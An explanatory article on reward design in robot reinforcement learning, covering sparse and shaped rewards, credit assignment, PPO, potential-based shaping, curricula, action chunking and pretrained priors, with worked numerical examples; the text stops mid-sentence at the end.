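# Reward misspecification and sparse rewards in robot reinforcement learning, and the use of pretrained priors to compensate

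## What does a reward function tell a robot?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. In robotics, the system is usually a neural network that controls an arm, a hand or a pair of legs. Engineers write a reward function, a rule that calculates the reward from what just happened, rather than giving the network the correct motion. An algorithm then adjusts the network to increase the total reward.

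Writing a reward function for a task with several stages is hard. If the function rewards only the exact goal, the robot often has nothing to learn from, because it almost never reaches that goal by chance. Functions that give more guidance often reward behaviour that the engineer did not intend. Much recent work tries to avoid both problems by using models pretrained on internet text and images or on recordings of robots.

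### The formal setting

For example, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper might have to reach a cube on a table, grasp it, lift it and place it on a marked target. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), includes a similar pick-and-place robot as an example. Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the world is in a state $S_t$, which here includes the arm's joint angles and velocities and the cube's position. The arm takes an action $A_t$, such as a set of motor voltages. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and the world is in a new state $S_{t+1}$. Training changes the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a reset to success or a time limit, and the horizon is the number of steps in it.

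The algorithm tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the arm receives 1 when it places the cube and 0 on every other step. If it places the cube on step 100, the return from the start is $0.99^{99}$, or about 0.37. If it places the cube on step 50, the return is about 0.61. Discounting therefore favours speed even though the reward function has no term for it. With $\gamma = 1$, both attempts have a return of 1, so the faster one is not favoured.

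The theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A single camera image rarely does, which matters when the reward must be computed from images.

### Three rewards for the same cube

The simplest reward for this task is 1 if the cube is within 2.5 cm of the target and the arm is still, and 0 otherwise. *ManiSkill2* (2023), a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, uses this success test for its cube-picking task. A reward that is zero on almost every step is called a sparse reward.

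A second option adds up measurements of how the attempt is going:

$$r = -w_1\, d(\text{gripper}, \text{cube}) + w_2\, \mathbf{1}[\text{grasped}] + w_3\, \mathbf{1}[\text{lifted}] - w_4\, d(\text{cube}, \text{target}) + w_5\, \mathbf{1}[\text{placed}]$$

Here $d$ is a distance, each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and the designer picks the weights. For the shorter task of lifting a cube, one reward program in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) has weights of −0.5 on the distance to the cube, 0.5 on the grasp, 1.0 on the lift and −0.1 on large actions. Designers often replace the raw distance with a curve that stays between 0 and 1. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) uses $1 - \tanh(10d)$, with $d$ in metres. This equals 0.54 when the gripper is 5 cm from the block and 0.24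 at 10 cm, but only 0.005 at 30 cm, so an arm that starts far away gets very little reward from it.

The weighted sum is a dense reward, because it gives informative feedback on most steps. It is also a shaped reward: the designer began with the success condition and added terms to speed up learning. (Shaping terms of one special form, known as potential-based, leave the best policy unchanged. Most hand-written terms do not have that form.)

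Researchers use the label "sparse" loosely. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses a "sparse" reward of 0.2 at the moment of a successful grasp and 1 at placement. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* uses a "sparse" lifting reward of 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it. Both give nothing while the arm is approaching the object, but learning is easier when the arm is rewarded for grasping than when it must finish the whole task first, so the reward formula is a better guide than the label.

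The third reward is a learned score. A neural network, the reward model, receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the cube on the target" and outputs a number. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to build reward models. Some methods measure how well the current image matches the text of the goal. Another, TOPReward, queries a pretrained model on whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. Neither needs training examples for the task, but according to the survey, the raw scores are not calibrated measures of progress and often need rescaling or a threshold. A single image can also be ambiguous. A gripper that holds the cube just above the target looks the same whether it is about to let go or has just picked up a cube that was already in place. Reward models that receive a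 short video can distinguish these cases, but they are slower. A learned reward can be dense, if the model scores every frame, or sparse, if it scores only the end of the attempt.

### The training reward and the task metric

The task metric measures what the designer wants, and the designer uses it to judge the finished policy. The algorithm may have maximised a different number. The first reward matches the task metric if both use the same test of success, but the weighted sum and the learned score can differ from it.

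*Support2Sim* (2026) shows the separation in practice. It trains a simulated robot on the same placement task twice, changing only the reward. One version uses a dense reward that increases through approach, alignment, grasp, lift, transport, release and success. The other gives 1 if the final step is a success and 0 otherwise. The dense reward counts an object as lifted at 4 cm. A separate lift metric is stricter: the robot must keep hold of the object for one second while even its underside stays 5 cm or more clear of the surface it was resting on. A policy that raised the object to 4.5 cm and dropped it would reach the reward's lift stage but fail the metric. The researchers also chose which saved copy of the network to keep by its success rate, using the dense return only to break ties.

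Researchers also choose what counts as success. *MOTIF* (2026) uses a cube-picking task with the same name as the one in *ManiSkill2*, but defines success as raising the cube more than 2.5 cm above the table. An arm that lifts the cube but never carries it anywhere succeeds in *MOTIF* and fails in *ManiSkill2*, so the two papers' success rates are not comparable. Neither test checks whether the arm knocked something over on the way.

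Sutton and Barto argue that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." In their chess example, a program rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them and still lose the game. By that standard, the 1-at-success reward is correct and the weighted sum is a mistake, but designers write weighted sums anyway because of how the algorithms learn.

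### Value, advantage and PPO

The value of a state is the return that the robot can expect from that state onward if it keeps following its current policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Under a policy that can finish the job, a state with the cube in the gripper above the target has a high value, and a state in which the cube has rolled off the table has a low one. The advantage of an action is how much better the robot can expect to do by taking that action now than by acting as the policy usually does:

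$$A_\pi(s,a) = q_\pi(s,a) - v_\pi(s)$$

Here $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the open gripper is around the cube and the value of that state is 0.30. If the expected return is 0.50 for closing the fingers and 0.10 for moving sideways, their advantages are +0.20 and −0.20.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common way to use advantages to improve a policy. The robot, or many simulated copies of it, runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps. A second network estimates the value of each state, and the algorithm computes each action's advantage by comparing what followed with that estimate. It then makes actions with positive advantage more probable and actions with negative advantage less probable. The advantage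 estimates describe the old policy and become unreliable as the new one moves away from it, so PPO removes the incentive for large changes. At the usual setting, if an action with positive advantage starts at a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% doesn't improve the training objective any further until the robot collects new attempts. On seven simulated control tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. The negative score was due to a collapse on one task.

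PPO finds new behaviour mainly through the randomness of its policy. According to OpenAI's tutorial *Proximal Policy Optimization*, this randomness usually shrinks during training because the updates reinforce behaviour that has already earned rewards, and the policy may get stuck in a local optimum.

### Why a simulator offers more choice of reward

A simulator calculates the cube's exact position, so a reward function can read it from memory. A physical arm's joint sensors don't measure where the cube is, so the robot has to estimate its position, usually from cameras, and the gripper tends to block the view at the moment of the grasp. The weighted sum that takes a few lines of code in simulation therefore requires a working perception system on a real table, and every error in that system becomes an error in the reward.

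For this reason many detailed rewards exist only in simulation. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), a study of robots that stack irregular blocks, has a staged reward designed for a simulated agent that receives object positions directly. One lifting term grows steadily as the centre of the block rises from 5.5 to 10 cm. Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise write that rewards computed from the state of the world suit simulators and laboratories with extra sensors much better than open, everyday scenes. Even the 1-at-success reward takes work outside simulation, since someone or something has to check each attempt and then put the cube back. Much of the appeal of a learned score is that it needs only the camera.

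One way around the problem is to train in simulation and move the finished policy to the real arm. The policy can learn from rendered images while the simulator computes the reward from exact positions, and the finished policy needs no reward. *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI* (Tao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) trained a cube-picking policy on simulated images and reported an average success rate of 91.6% on a real robot over three training runs. The simulation must resemble the real scene closely enough, which is easier to achieve for a rigid cube than for a towel.

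### Three separate problems

Exploration failure occurs when the robot rarely or never finds behaviour that earns reward. Under the 1-at-success reward, an untrained arm moves around without shifting the cube, so every attempt scores 0. *Support2Sim* started 40% of training episodes much closer to a reward, with the hand already above the grasp point, the object already in the gripper, or the object held over the goal.

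In credit-assignment failure, the rewards do arrive, but the algorithm cannot determine which earlier actions produced them. Suppose the arm places the cube on step 100 because it approached from a good angle on step 30. The algorithm receives one reward for a hundred actions. An accurate value network would show expected future reward rising at step 30. Early in training the network is inaccurate, so the useful action is hard to distinguish from the irrelevant ones around it.

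Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the training reward and what the designer wants. A robot can still learn the wrong behaviour when exploration and credit assignment both work well. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* includes feedback on a training run in which the agent had learned to grasp the cube reliably. According to that feedback, the balance of reward terms could lead the agent to grasp the cube without lifting it. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the training reward but badly on the intended task.

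Training records usually help to tell these problems apart. In an exploration failure, almost no attempts succeed. In a credit-assignment failure, some attempts succeed, but the success rate does not climb. When the reward is misspecified, the return climbs while the success rate lags behind or falls. Adding reward terms helps with exploration and credit assignment but increases the risk of misspecification, because each term is another guess about how the task should go and may be wrong.

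### Judge, teacher and starting policy

A pretrained prior is knowledge from earlier training on other data. In current robot learning, most of it comes from two kinds of model. A vision-language model (VLM) has learned from images and text and can describe or score what a camera records. *What Foundation Models can Bring for Robot Learning in Manipulation* (Li, Jin et al., 2024) gives CLIP and GPT-4V as early examples. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Internet text and images lack the manipulation data a VLA needs, so researchers record robots at work and train the model mostly by behaviour cloning, which is supervised training to reproduce the recorded actions.

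A prior can serve as a judge, with a VLM supplying the reward, as in the learned score for the cube. The robot still has to discover the behaviour for itself, and any errors in the VLM's scores become part of its objective. *RoboReward* (January 2026) found that VLMs were far worse at scoring robot performance than at comparable tasks on images or text.

In distillation, a new policy learns partly by matching the actions of an existing policy, called the teacher, which serves as the prior. The reward can stay sparse because the teacher's actions lead the new policy towards the parts of the task where reward occurs.

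Reinforcement learning can also start from the pretrained policy and improve it directly. *Beyond Imitation* does this with two VLAs, training OpenVLA on a dense reward and π0.5 on the reward of 0.2 for a grasp and 1 for placement. A policy that already grasps the cube in some attempts will earn the 0.2 without a distance term. Sutton and Barto recommend in a footnote that knowledge about how to do a task go into the initial policy or the initial value function. A judge that scores only whether the cube is on the target is consistent with this advice, but one that scores progress along the way puts a view of how to do the task back into the reward.

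## Why does learning stall when reward is rare or late?

A robot that receives 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise has to finish it by accident before it can learn anything. The algorithm then has to work out which actions contributed to the success. Both steps get harder as tasks get longer. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still lists sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

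### Finding the first success

Suppose a robot must open a drawer, pick up a cube, put it in the drawer and close the drawer. Suppose also that an untrained policy completes each stage by chance in 1 episode in 20, once it has completed the stages before it. The chances multiply:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{160{,}000}$$

Full success therefore happens about once in 160,000 episodes, and about 37% of training runs of that length would contain no success. At ten seconds an episode, a single real arm would need more than 18 days of continuous motion to complete that many. A simulator running 4,096 copies of the robot completes them in about 39 rounds, so a sparse reward can work there. But each extra stage multiplies the number of episodes needed by 20. Six stages would take 64 million episodes, or more than 15,000 rounds.

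Now suppose the robot receives a signal after each stage. It needs about 20 episodes to open the drawer for the first time. If it can open the drawer reliably from then on, it needs about 20 more to pick up the cube, and so on, for roughly 80 episodes in total.

This calculation is idealised. Algorithms usually need many successes to learn a stage, so 80 is far too low for a whole training run. The stages also affect each other, since a half-open drawer makes it harder to put the cube in. And 1 in 20 is generous for an arm that moves at random. Better estimates would change the numbers a lot, but the numbers of attempts needed for each stage would still multiply together without intermediate signals and add together with them.

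Until the first success, every return is 0 and PPO's value network learns to predict 0, so every advantage is 0. The gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise the expected return, is then zero. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that the gradient is zero for any policy that never visits a rewarding state, however bad the policy is.

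Random motion also searches inefficiently because the movements cancel out. If a gripper moves at 10 cm per second and picks a new random direction at every control step, then at 5 steps per second it is typically about 14 cm from its starting point after ten seconds. At 50 steps per second, it is only about 4.5 cm away. Moving steadily in one direction, it would have covered a metre.

### One success, hundreds of actions

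*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines credit assignment as estimating, from experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. In its standard example, an agent must pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. Exploration has to produce the first successful episodes before credit assignment can estimate how much picking up the key contributed. The survey describes the number of successes needed for this as an open question, and cites evidence that PPO and other common algorithms struggle to learn from a few isolated ones.

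The survey also distinguishes delayed rewards from sparse ones. A robot arm that throws balls at a bin and gets its score five seconds later has a delayed reward, but if it hits the bin half the time, the reward is not sparse. When a reward is sparse, success is so rare that most actions make no difference to the outcome. A long manipulation task with a single reward at the end usually has both problems.

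The simplest policy-gradient method shows why a single success carries so little information. After an episode with return $G$, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

Each term in the sum is the change that would make one of the robot's actions more probable, and the same $G$ multiplies every term. If the robot succeeded after 500 actions, the update therefore reinforces all 500, including the one that bumped the table. Successful episodes without the bump make it less probable, so the mistake averages out, but only over many successes.

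When success is rare, an algorithm can need a very large number of episodes to detect an improvement. Suppose a better approach angle raises the success rate from 1% to 1.2%. To detect the difference at two standard errors, the algorithm would need about 22,000 episodes with the better angle and 22,000 without it. If the same relative improvement took the success rate from 30% to 36%, it would need about 490 of each.

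When reward is rare, the estimated gradient changes a lot from one batch of episodes to the next, because it depends on which few episodes happened to succeed. This variance grows with episode length. With one reward at the end, the estimate adds up a noisy term for every action, so going from 50 actions to 500 raises the variance roughly tenfold. The algorithm then needs about ten times as many episodes for an equally precise estimate.

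Algorithms can reduce the variance by bootstrapping, which means using the value network's estimate for a later state instead of waiting for the actual rewards. This introduces bias, since the estimate may be wrong.

### Discounting and control frequency

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.61 if it is 50 steps away, but only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, if it is 500 steps away. A typical error of 0.02 in the value network's estimates would obscure the distant reward but not the nearer one.

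Those two cases can be the same task. A ten-second placement takes 50 steps at 5 actions per second and 500 steps at 50 actions per second. Faster control helps the robot react to a slipping cube, but it puts ten times as many decisions between the start and the reward.

The designer can raise the discount factor to 0.999, which again leaves about 0.61 of the reward after 500 steps. But the algorithm must still work out which of the 500 actions led to the reward. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, measure the effective horizon as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which here rises from 100 steps to 1,000. They note that learning slows as the horizon grows, because the usual one-step update carries reward information back only one step at a time.

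### Vanishing policy gradients

More episodes reduce the variance of a gradient estimate, but on some long tasks the true gradient is itself close to zero. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for a chain of $H+2$ states. The agent has four actions, only one of which leads towards the goal, and it receives a reward only at the far end. Suppose the policy gives every action some probability, but gives the correct one less than 1/4 in every state. The size of the gradient is then at most

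$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{H/4}$$

The same bound covers many of the higher derivatives, so an algorithm that uses the curvature of the objective has the same problem. As stated, the theorem applies to the ordinary gradient only when $H$ is above about 560. At $H = 600$ the bound is about $10^{-72}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Yet the policy's return is at least 75 below the best possible return, which is at most 601. A tiny gradient is therefore no evidence that training has found a good policy.

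Agarwal and colleagues note that algorithms designed to seek out unfamiliar states can still solve the chain with a reasonable number of samples, but they treat each state separately, which is impractical for a robot with continuous joint angles. The theorem also depends on every episode starting at the same end of the chain. The paper proves that gradient ascent gets close to the best return if the starting states cover the states that the best policy visits. The chain is also harsher than most robot tasks, where many actions move the gripper closer to the cube.

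### A billion steps of data and still no success

Exploration and credit assignment usually fail together, so it is hard to tell how much horizon length alone contributes. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) largely removed exploration from the problem by using offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of recordings and makes no new attempts. Scripted controllers generated up to one billion steps of simulated experience for each of four tasks: arranging eight cubes, two button puzzles for a robot arm, and a maze for a humanoid. The reward was sparse, and the policies received exact object positions, so vision was not an obstacle.

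They tested behaviour cloning and three standard offline algorithms. None of the four solved every task, even with the full billion steps, and all four failed completely on the eight-cube task. They then trained one of the algorithms with networks up to 35 times larger, which helped on some tasks but didn't solve the eight-cube one. The same algorithms could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts, so the data probably didn't cause the failures.

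Park and colleagues attribute the stall to long horizons, and they tested one mechanism on a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The training data covered the lock evenly, so the agent didn't have to explore. A one-step algorithm learned the value of each state from its own estimate for the next state. A second version added up 64 rewards before using an estimate. On a lock with 4,096 states, information from the end passes through about 4,096 successive estimates in the one-step version and about 64 in the 64-step version.

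The one-step version's performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Its value estimates were also much less accurate, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, so the problem would not have shown up in the training loss.

Using several real rewards before each estimate improved results on many of the robot tasks, but it was not enough for the task with eight cubes. That task needed a two-level policy, in which one network proposes a nearby subgoal and another picks the actions to reach it. SHARSA, the researchers' method, shortens both the chain of estimates and the policy's planning distance. It was the only method with meaningful success on all four tasks, but no method mastered all of them.

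### Choosing several actions at once

Action chunking shortens the horizon more directly. The policy outputs a short sequence of actions, such as five, and the robot carries out all of them before the policy chooses again. A 500-step task then has 100 decisions. In Li and colleagues' Q-chunking method, the value network also scores whole sequences, so each update moves information about a reward back five steps.

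Adding up several rewards without chunks can bias the value estimate, because the recorded rewards may come from actions that the current policy would no longer take. Q-chunking avoids this bias because its value network receives the exact action sequence that produced the rewards. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) identifies another bias that remains, which arises because the recorded robot may have adjusted its later actions to what happened along the way, while a policy that commits to a sequence in advance cannot.

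Li and colleagues tested the method on 25 simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards. Most methods trained for a million steps on recordings, then for another million while the robot made new attempts. FQL and RLPD are existing algorithms. FQL keeps its policy close to the recorded behaviour. RLPD learns from the recordings without that constraint and has no separate offline phase. The table gives the final success rates in per cent.

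| Method | Three cubes | Four cubes | All 25 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQL, one action at a time | 18 | 3 | 58 |
| FQL, several rewards per update | 1 | 36 | 57 |
| FQL with chunks | 53 | 77 | 86 |
| RLPD, one action at a time | 41 | 0 | 67 |
| RLPD with chunks | 11 | 7 | 61 |

Chunks raised FQL's average by 28 points but lowered RLPD's by 6, probably because a longer sequence helps only if it is a sensible movement. The recordings contain such movements, and FQL keeps the policy near them. In the first 1,000 steps of new attempts on a three-cube task, a robot using chunks with this kind of constraint paused less and covered more space than one choosing single actions. *SEAR* (2026) also found that simply adding chunks to a policy gave poor results. Much of the benefit in the table therefore depends on prior data.

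On the three-cube tasks, longer chunks improved performance only up to a length of 10. Agents using chunks of 25 learned quickly at first but finished lower, and those using chunks of 50 never succeeded. A robot cannot correct a slipping grasp in the middle of a chunk, and longer sequences are harder to predict. Li and colleagues chose the length by hand, and the best length may differ between reaching across the table and closing the fingers.

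### Hindsight experience replay

Human demonstrations can supply the first successes, and so can guidance from a pretrained VLA. Several older remedies need neither. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, turns failed attempts into successful examples of a different task. For moving a cube, it works as follows:

1. The policy receives the target position as an input, along with the state. The reward is 1 if the cube is at that position and 0 otherwise.
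2. The robot tries to move the cube to target A, but the cube ends up at B.
3. The algorithm stores the attempt, with its reward of 0.
4. It also stores a copy in which B replaces A as the target, and recalculates the rewards. The copy now ends in success.
5. The algorithm trains on both versions. As the policy learns to reach more positions, it gets better at reaching the ones the designer asked for.

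The robot now gets useful feedback without any distance term in the reward. The method requires goals that a computer can check for any outcome, which on a real table means measuring where the cube ended up. It also requires an algorithm that can learn from old data with changed goals. Standard PPO cannot do this, because it learns from recent attempts by its current policy.

The method fails if the robot never affects the object. If the gripper doesn't touch the cube, B is where the cube started, so every sequence of actions counts as a success and the copies contain no information about grasping. In the drawer task, the robot might learn to push the cube around from its early attempts, but none of them would end with the cube inside a closed drawer, so the algorithm would have no example of that outcome to relabel. Luck is also a problem, because if the cube bounces off the gripper and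 lands at B, the copy records the accident as a way to reach B.

Relabelling doesn't remove the difficulty of a long horizon either. Park and colleagues' recordings came with no goals or rewards, so they had to assign goals afterwards for training. The standard algorithms still failed with eight cubes.

### Auxiliary tasks

Scheduled Auxiliary Control (SAC-X), which DeepMind researchers published in 2018, gives the robot simpler tasks to practise alongside the main one. For the drawer task, the designer might add separate rewards for touching the cube, lifting it and moving the drawer. Each reward has its own policy, and a scheduler switches between them during an episode, so the robot might run the drawer policy for a few seconds and then the lifting policy. All the policies learn from all the data, because the algorithm can calculate every reward for every step.

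The main policy can therefore learn from states that it would rarely have reached on its own. Because it trains only on the main reward, rather than on a weighted sum of rewards, a badly chosen auxiliary task wastes time but doesn't change what counts as success.

The designer still has to know which smaller tasks lead to the main one, and the robot needs a way to detect each of them. If the list for a peg-insertion task includes grasping and lifting but not alignment, the robot must find alignment by chance. The robot also needs to find a useful sequence in which to run the policies. With eight policies and four time slots per episode, a random scheduler picks any particular sequence once in 4,096 episodes on average. A scheduler can learn better sequences from the main reward, but only after the robot has earned some.

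### Curricula

A curriculum starts with easy versions of a task and makes them harder as the robot improves. One approach works backwards from the goal. The drawer task would begin with the cube already inside the drawer, so the robot only has to close it. Once it can do that, episodes start with the cube in the gripper, then with the drawer open and the cube on the table, and finally from the normal starting position. Under the idealised numbers above, each new stage takes about 20 episodes to find, so the total is again around 80, even though the robot is still rewarded only for finishing the whole task. *Support2Sim* relies on the same effect when it starts many episodes partway through the task, and Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee for well-spread starting states gives this some theoretical support.

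Such a curriculum requires starting the robot and the objects partway through the task. A simulator can do this instantly, but on a real table a person or another controller has to set up each attempt. The starting states must also resemble those the robot will reach on its own. If every practice episode starts with the cube held squarely, the robot may fail when its own grasp leaves the cube tilted.

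Training can also begin with fewer objects or a looser test of success. This avoids the need for special starting states, but the easy version may reward a habit that fails later. With a tolerance of 10 cm, dropping the cube from above the target might work well, while a tolerance of 2.5 cm requires the arm to lower it. The gradient also disappears again if the next version is so hard that the success rate falls back to zero. The jump in difficulty can be large. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the standard algorithms solved versions with fewer cubes but failed completely with eight.

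## Why is it hard to write a more informative reward by hand?

Rewarding progress as well as success gives a robot something to learn from early in training, but it also lets the robot earn reward without finishing the task.

Suppose the designer of the cube task gives the arm 1 for every 10 cm that the gripper moves towards the cube, nothing for moving away, and 10 for placing the cube, which ends the episode. The gripper moves 5 cm per step. By repeatedly going 10 cm forward and 10 cm back, it earns 1 every four steps, or 50 in a 200-step episode. An arm that starts 40 cm away and completes the task earns 14, with 4 for the approach and 10 for the placement. Without a time limit, the back-and-forth motion would earn an unlimited amount. A discount factor of 0.99 per step would cap it at about 25, which is still more than 14.

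Now suppose the arm earns 0.5 for every step it holds the cube near the target, and still earns 10 for placing it. Hovering for 200 steps earns 100, or about 43 with a discount factor of 0.99, so either way the arm earns more by hovering than by finishing. The weighted sum in the first section has the same weakness because it rewards the grasp and the lift on every step.

Whether the obvious fixes work depends on other settings. The designer could raise the placement reward to 150, but if a colleague later extends the time limit to 500 steps, hovering earns 250. The designer could instead subtract 0.2 per step to encourage the arm to finish. But if the episode also ends when the cube falls off the table, an arm that takes 100 steps to place the cube scores −10, while one that knocks it onto the floor in 10 steps scores −2.

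### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of added term is safe whatever the task. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state, and adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

$$R'_{t+1} = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)$$

The theorem says that any policy that is optimal for $R'$ is also optimal for $R$, and the reverse. To see why, add up the extra terms over an episode of $T$ steps, discounting each one as the return does:

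$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)\big] = \big[\gamma\Phi(S_1) - \Phi(S_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(S_2) - \gamma\Phi(S_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(S_T) - \Phi(S_0)$$

Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. In a task that never ends, with $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded potentials, $\gamma^T\Phi(S_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Only $-\Phi(S_0)$ remains, and the robot's actions can't change it because it depends only on the starting state.

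This removes any net reward for moving back and forth. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the cube, in units of 10 cm. With $\gamma = 1$, moving 10 cm closer adds 1 to the reward and moving 10 cm away subtracts 1, so a round trip adds nothing. This also removes the repeated reward for hovering near the target. If states there have a potential of 0.5, the arm receives about 0.5 once, on arrival. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each further step there subtracts 0.005.

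Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any added term without this form, there is some task in which every policy that is optimal under the new reward is suboptimal under the original one. A designer who knows the task well may still find another kind of term that works, but has no general guarantee.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) extends the result from optimal policies to imperfect ones. It proves that in tasks without an end, potential-based shaping preserves the order of any two policies that start from the same distribution of states. If the starting distributions differ, some potential will reverse the order. A designer who starts some episodes with the cube already in the gripper therefore shouldn't compare their shaped returns with those of normal episodes.

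### What happens when the episode ends

Robot episodes end, which leaves the term $\gamma^T\Phi(S_T)$ in the sum. The robot's actions affect the final state $S_T$, so this term can change which policy is best.

Suppose the potential is 15 when the cube is in the air and 0 when it is on the table, with $\gamma = 1$. An arm that places the cube earns 15 for lifting it, loses 15 for lowering it and earns 10 for the placement, for a total of 10. An arm that holds the cube up until time runs out keeps the 15. The usual fix is to set the potential to 0 in every state that ends the episode, including failures. An arm still holding the cube then loses 15 on the last step and finishes with 0.

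Time limits need more care. If the limit is part of the task, the potential should be 0 when time runs out, and the policy needs to know how much time remains. Often, though, the designer interrupts the robot only to start it again. The algorithm should then use the value network's estimate for the last state in place of the reward the robot would have gone on to collect. Shaping lowers the true value of that state by exactly $\Phi(S_T)$, which cancels the leftover term. If the algorithm treats the interruption as a real ending and the designer hasn't set the potential to 0, the guarantee no longer holds.

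Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a terminal state. Otherwise, the returns may not be finite, in which case they cannot be meaningfully compared.

### Why a useful potential is hard to find

The theorem holds for any potential, including one that is 0 everywhere and so adds nothing. The most helpful choice is the optimal value function $v_*$, the return that the best policy would get from each state. With $\Phi = v_*$, the expected shaped reward is 0 for the best action and negative for every worse one. The robot could then learn each decision from its immediate reward, even in a 500-step task.

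But anyone who knows $v_*$ has already solved the task. The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) assumes, in its work on teacher-designed rewards, that the teacher has the optimal policy and its value function and uses them to write rewards that speed up another agent's learning. That makes sense for teaching, but an engineer with a new manipulation task has neither the optimal policy nor its value function.

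In practice, the engineer guesses a potential, usually one based on distance to the goal. This works when the direct route is the right one. In the drawer task from the previous section, a potential that increases as the cube gets closer to the inside of the drawer encourages the arm to push the cube against the closed front. To open the drawer, the arm has to put the cube down or leave it alone, which the potential does not reward. The shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but the arm may take longer to find that policy than it would with no shaping.

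Wiewiora showed in 2003 that for simple value-learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the initial value estimate. A designer who supplies a good potential therefore supplies part of what the algorithm would otherwise have to learn.

Gupta and colleagues examined how much such knowledge can reduce the number of attempts needed for learning in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022). Their algorithm explores by adding reward bonuses for unfamiliar states. The designer supplies a rough estimate of each state's optimal value, which must be accurate to within a known factor. The algorithm uses this estimate to reduce the bonuses and cap its optimistic guesses about each state's value, so it can stop exploring states that cannot lead to a good result. The number of attempts it needs then depends more on the states that remain than on the total number,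 though a very loose estimate rules out few states. The proof covers tasks with a finite number of states, so it explains how shaping can help but does not predict how much it will help a particular robot arm.

### Penalties and trade-offs

Some reward terms express a goal of their own rather than a hint about how to do the task. A designer who penalises collisions usually wants fewer of them, even if the robot then finishes the task less often. Potential-based shaping doesn't help here because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the penalty is meant to change it. The designer has to decide how many successes to give up to avoid one collision, and most people have no ready answer.

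Muslimani and colleagues give an example with a self-driving car. A successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so driving has a higher expected return than staying parked. This holds as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. A designer who looks only at the three returns can easily miss this because the crash penalty looks severe.

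Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend calculating such break-even points and comparing them with the risk people accept. This is one of eight checks they applied to the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Two others are whether the reward ranks pairs of trips in the same order as people do, and whether it includes shaping without a safety guarantee. Most of the reward functions failed the tests for these three checks, and on some tests all of them failed.

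The researchers judged that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and that another two arguably did. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. Each behaviour is usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues warn that such terms can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the car can reach, and a designer may mistake the faster learning for success.

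In manipulation, a penalty can also stop learning when the best policy is still the right one. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, trained a simulated arm to press a button in a box. Their normal reward was

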